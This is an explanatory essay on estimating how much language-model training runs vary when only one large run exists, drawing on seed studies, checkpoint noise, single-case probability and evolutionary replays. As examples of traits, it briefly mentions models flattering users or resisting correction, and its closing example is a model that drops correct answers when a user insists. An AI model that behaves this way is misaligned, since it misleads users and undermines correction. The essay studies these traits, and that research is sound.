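The trends reported so far are much more gradual. If the variance of a benchmark score fell at the same rate as disagreement between the Pythia runs, the score's standard deviation would shrink by a factor of only 1.2 between 410 million and seven billion parameters. A researcher with ten seeds at each size would almost certainly miss that decrease, and one with 100 would have only about an even chance of detecting it. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues could measure their trend with ten runs or fewer per size because they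 compared the runs' predictions across a large body of text, whereas a benchmark gives one score per run.

Pooling several experiments is a cheaper way to measure the spread at one size. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) tested combinations of design choices in small models, with 16 configurations in all. It trained one configuration five times and the other 15 twice. A pair of runs says very little about variance by itself, but the study combined all of them:

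variance = [4 × (variance of the five runs) + ½ × (sum of the 15 squared differences)] / 19

The half is needed because the difference between two runs has twice the variance of one run. The result was a standard deviation of 0.0036 nats, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.0027 to 0.0053. Before repeating any runs, the study had estimated the noise from the pattern of effects among the 16 configurations, assuming that most of the design choices did nothing. That method gave a typical chance error of 0.0102 nats in each measured effect, more than five times the roughly 0.0018 that the repeated runs imply for effects measured with one run per configuration. The pooled figure also depends on an assumption, that every configuration is equally noisy, which would fail if one of them were prone to diverge.

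If the Pythia trend continued from 410 million parameters to a hypothetical model with a trillion, disagreement would fall to about a third of its starting level. With the steeper trend of the Delphi models, it would fall to about a fifth. Both forecasts leave some disagreement, and they aren't very far apart for a model about 2,400 times larger.

The bigger risk is that the variance between runs may not change smoothly with scale, in which case a trend fitted on one side of a spike would miss it. *A Tale of Two Variances* (2026), which studies neural networks that estimate their own uncertainty, warns that this variance can spike as the training set grows, making a single run less reliable than one trained on less data. Variance would also spike as model size increases if, at some sizes, only some runs learned a skill.

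### What the large run itself can supply

At larger sizes, researchers often train with each method only once, so they can't measure how much results vary between runs. Hu and colleagues point to two recent comparisons of training methods, at one to eight billion parameters, that did this. In Hu and colleagues' own experiments, one method at 1.3 billion parameters trained normally with two of three seeds and diverged with the third, so a researcher with a single run would have judged the method sound or useless depending on the seed.

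A single run produces many checkpoints, and its benchmark scores vary from one to the next. Over the last 30 checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter model, accuracy on ARC-Challenge varied over a range of 1.7 points. For *Signal and Noise*, David Heineman's team at Ai2 tested whether this variation between checkpoints could be used to estimate the variation between runs. The team trained ten models of that size with different initializations and ten with different data orders. It averaged the last 20 checkpoints of each run to remove the variation between checkpoints, measured how much the averages differed between runs, and compared the two kinds of variation on the same benchmark.

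Benchmarks whose scores varied more between checkpoints also varied more between runs. Across benchmarks, checkpoint noise accounted for 82% of the variation in initialization noise and 86% of the variation in data-order noise (R² of 0.82 and 0.86). The two kinds of noise therefore rise and fall together, but they aren't necessarily equal, since R² would be 1 even if run-to-run noise were always exactly three times checkpoint noise.

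Madaan and colleagues trained ten models with seven billion parameters each, which allows a rough check at a larger size. The table compares the spread across those runs with the checkpoint noise that Heineman's team measured in OLMo 2 7B, both as a percentage of the average score. It leaves out MMLU, where the results depend heavily on the question format.

| Test | Spread across ten seeds | Spread across 30 late checkpoints |
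|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| PIQA | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| SIQA | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| ARC-C | 2.2% | 1.4% |
| GSM8K | 12.7% | 5.3% |
| HumanEval | 14.7% | 6.3% |

The order is the same in both columns, and the figures differ by a factor of about 2.4 at most. This match is surprisingly close, since the figures come from different models and OLMo 2 trained on many times more text. The tests themselves probably explain much of it. A short test or a low average score inflates both figures, and answers to the same borderline questions can change between two checkpoints or two seeds.

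Variation between the late checkpoints of one run is a useful guide to variation between runs when both come from the same borderline questions, which is why checkpoint noise can work for benchmark scores. It must fail for a trait that training settles early. Suppose that half of all seeds adopt a shortcut in the first tenth of training and never drop it, and that models with the shortcut score 20 on some test while the others score 80. The standard deviation between runs is then 30 points, but within any one run, either every late checkpoint has the shortcut or none does, so the scores might vary by a single point.

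Experiments on smaller networks suggest that some differences arise this early. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) reports the same early sensitivity that Kwok and colleagues found. Changing the weights by about one part in ten million early in training could leave two copies of a network with a substantial loss barrier between them, while disturbances after a certain point had far less effect. Das and colleagues also cite work in which finished language models still carried identifiable traces of their training seed. All the late checkpoints of one run share those traces, so comparing them can't show what another seed would have left.

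### Experiments inside one run

A single run can also contain controlled experiments. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) carried out ten at once while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens. They altered 1.8% of the training data, for example by planting facts about invented people and places and adding answers to benchmark questions. Answers that appeared four times raised the model's score on the affected questions by about one point, and answers that appeared 144 times raised it by 19 points.

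Five of the ten experiments repeated earlier studies that had each used separate training runs, and all five reached the same broad conclusions. This is modest evidence that the effects don't depend on one particular random seed. Because the experiments could have interfered with one another, Bordt and Pawelczyk developed a test for interference that continues training from an existing checkpoint. They found that any interference was negligible.

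Researchers can get around the shortage of runs by planting hundreds of facts for one model to learn and counting each fact as a separate trial. This works only for traits that come in many separable pieces, such as individual facts or memorised passages. A model has one general tendency to flatter people or to resist correction, so a single run still provides only one sample of such a trait.

### Whether one run has a probability

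Philosophers disagree about whether there is an answer to how likely the large run was to turn out as it did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* sets out the main positions. On the simplest, a probability is the share of actual cases in which something happened. A coin tossed exactly once then has a probability of heads of either 0 or 100%, however fair it is. Philosophers call this the problem of the single case. On this view, a large run that shows a trait had a 100% probability of showing it, because it happened only once.

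Richard von Mises defined probability only for endless sequences of trials, so he held that the phrase "probability of death" has no meaning when it refers to a single person. Karl Popper instead treated probability as a propensity, a physical tendency of a repeatable set-up to produce certain results in the long run. Others, including Ronald Giere, assign propensities to single occasions, but Donald Gillies objects that nobody could test such a claim.

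Training a model fits Popper's earlier view better than most historical events do, because a developer can write down the set-up, which consists of the data, the code and the way of choosing a seed. If the seed is a 32-bit number, there are about 4.3 billion possible runs. On perfectly repeatable hardware, a definite share of them would show the trait, though measuring that share would be too expensive. The share is a property of the set-up rather than of a single run, since the seed the developer picked would produce the same model every time. Real hardware and engineers' decisions about rescuing a run make the set-up less definite, but it is still meaningful to ask how often that set-up would produce the trait, even if nobody will repeat the run.

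Only one of those 4.3 billion runs exists, so any estimate has to come from other runs, and somebody has to choose which. This is the reference class problem. The encyclopedia illustrates it with a man's chance of living to 80, which differs according to whether we count him as a male or as a non-smoker. A training run also belongs to many classes. Suppose a trait appeared in 7 of 10 small runs on the same data as the run in question, but in only 2 of 12 equally large runs that other developers trained on different data. The estimate is 70% from the small runs and 17% from the large ones. If the developer insists on runs that share both data and size, only the run itself is left, and the answer is 100% again.

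A developer who treats the probability as a degree of belief must still choose which runs to base it on. Jonathan Fuller proposed treating probabilities this way for doctors, who apply medical trial results to individual patients. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replies that the doctor must still decide which objective considerations should shape the belief. Similarly, a developer who says "I am 70% confident" has to explain why the small runs should count for more than the twelve large ones.

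*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem across a large set of predictions, though they can't solve it for any single one. A developer could predict several hundred traits of a large model from small runs, then check whether about 70% of the traits given a 70% chance actually appear. A good match would support the choice of small runs as the reference class. But the traits of one model may be related, so several hundred of them would provide fewer independent tests than that number suggests, and even a perfect match would leave the chance of any particular trait open to dispute.

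### What biologists infer from replays

Evolutionary biologists also use small replays to learn about a history that happened once. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) surveyed 51 laboratory studies of 17 species. Populations that started out identical and lived in identical conditions usually changed in broadly the same direction, above all in fitness, or overall reproductive success. They differed more in their physical traits and more still in their genes. Populations with similar fitness in familiar conditions also tended to differ more when researchers moved them to new ones. Language models show much the same pattern, with nearly matching losses but different behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

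The replays changed what it is reasonable to expect of the history of life, which happened only once. Gould thought that chance effects pervaded that history. Blount and colleagues call this debatable because similar outcomes have proved common, at least among closely related populations and when "similar" is defined broadly. They describe which kinds of outcome tend to repeat and under what conditions, but they do not estimate how likely humans were to evolve.

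Other replays helped explain why only one of Lenski's twelve *E. coli* populations evolved the ability to feed on citrate. That population might have had an extremely rare mutation by luck, or earlier mutations found only in that population might have made the ability easier to evolve. When researchers restarted evolution from samples frozen at 16 points in the population's history, the ability evolved again only from generation 20,000 onwards, which suggests that earlier mutations played a part. Comparison with the other eleven populations had shown that the ability was unusual, but explaining it took frozen samples from the population that had it. Developers can similarly train branches from a large model's saved checkpoints.

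The review also warns against counting only successes. Sabre teeth evolved at least three times among the Carnivora, the order that includes cats and dogs, and once each in two other groups of mammals. It is hard to tell how strongly this supports the idea that evolution repeats itself, because nobody knows how many other predators faced the same conditions and did not evolve them. Reports of a striking behaviour in several large models have the same weakness unless somebody also counts the models that could have shown it and did not.

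In both the laboratory and the wild, closely related populations evolved in similar ways more often than distantly related ones. In WashU's *Replaying the tape of life*, Losos sees little use in adding more cases to lists of repeated and unrepeated outcomes, and would rather ask why evolution repeats itself in some cases and not in others.

The best way to judge whether a large run resembles small ones is to ask what determines the trait being compared. D'Amour and colleagues' account of underspecification suggests part of the answer for neural networks. A trait that lowers the training loss will probably appear in a larger run too, but if the loss leaves a trait underspecified, chance can determine it at any size. A developer learns more about the large run by knowing which case applies than by training ten more small models with different seeds.

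### A trait in seven of ten small runs

Suppose a developer has one large model that drops a correct answer whenever a user insists the answer is wrong. To find out why, the developer trains ten billion-parameter models on the same data with different seeds. Seven also drop correct answers when a user insists, and three don't.

This data doesn't always produce the trait at a billion parameters, since three of the ten runs didn't develop it. The rate at that size is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 35% to 93%. A fair coin would land heads at least seven times in ten tosses 17% of the time, so the developer can't say with confidence that most small runs would develop the trait.

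The philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed a formula for predicting the next case from earlier ones. If s_j of the first s cases had a certain result, and k results are possible, then

chance that the next case has that result = (s_j + λ/k) / (s + λ)

The number λ sets how strongly the prediction leans towards treating all results as equally likely. Carnap's axioms yield the formula only when there are more than two possible results, so the developer has to assume it for a yes-or-no trait. The chance that an eleventh small model gives in is 8/12, or 67%, with λ = 2, and 60% with λ = 10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the objection that any choice of λ is arbitrary, but here the choice matters less than the second premise.

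Nobody will pay for a second large run, but the developer can estimate the chance that it would give in. If large runs give in exactly as often as small ones, the developer can pool all eleven results, and with λ = 2 the chance is 9/13, or 69%. If small runs provide no evidence about large ones, the developer can use only the one large run, and the same formula gives 2/3, or 67%.

The two answers are almost identical, but the first has much more evidence behind it. If every rate was equally plausible at the start, the 95% interval for the rate among large runs is 43% to 90% in the first case and 16% to 99% in the second. If a developer reports only "about two-thirds", readers can't tell whether the small runs mattered.

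The match between the large model and most of the small ones is also weak evidence that they are alike. If the developer initially gave a 50% chance that the small-run rate carries over, seeing the trait in the large run would raise that chance only to 57%. Runs at intermediate sizes would be better evidence, but ten at each size may not be enough. If the trait appeared in three of ten runs at one size and seven of ten at another, the difference could be due to chance. With a true rate of 50% at both sizes, a gap at least that large would occur about 12% of the time.

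The developer might suspect a particular cause, such as conversations in the training data in which an assistant backs down, and could test this by training ten more small models without those conversations. If the true rates of giving in were 70% with the conversations and 20% without, at most 2 runs in 10 would give in either way. At least 5 of every 7 small models that give in after training on the conversations would therefore do so because of them. Applying this reasoning to the large model again depends on the second premise. Training a branch of the large model from an early checkpoint without the conversations would be a more direct test, though it would miss anything that happened before that checkpoint.

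On this evidence, the developer should expect a second large run to give in, at odds of roughly two to one, but should not be surprised if it holds firm. The developer can't say that the data makes models behave this way, because three small models trained on the same data do not, but seven other seeds produced the trait, so it shouldn't be dismissed as a fluke of one seed.
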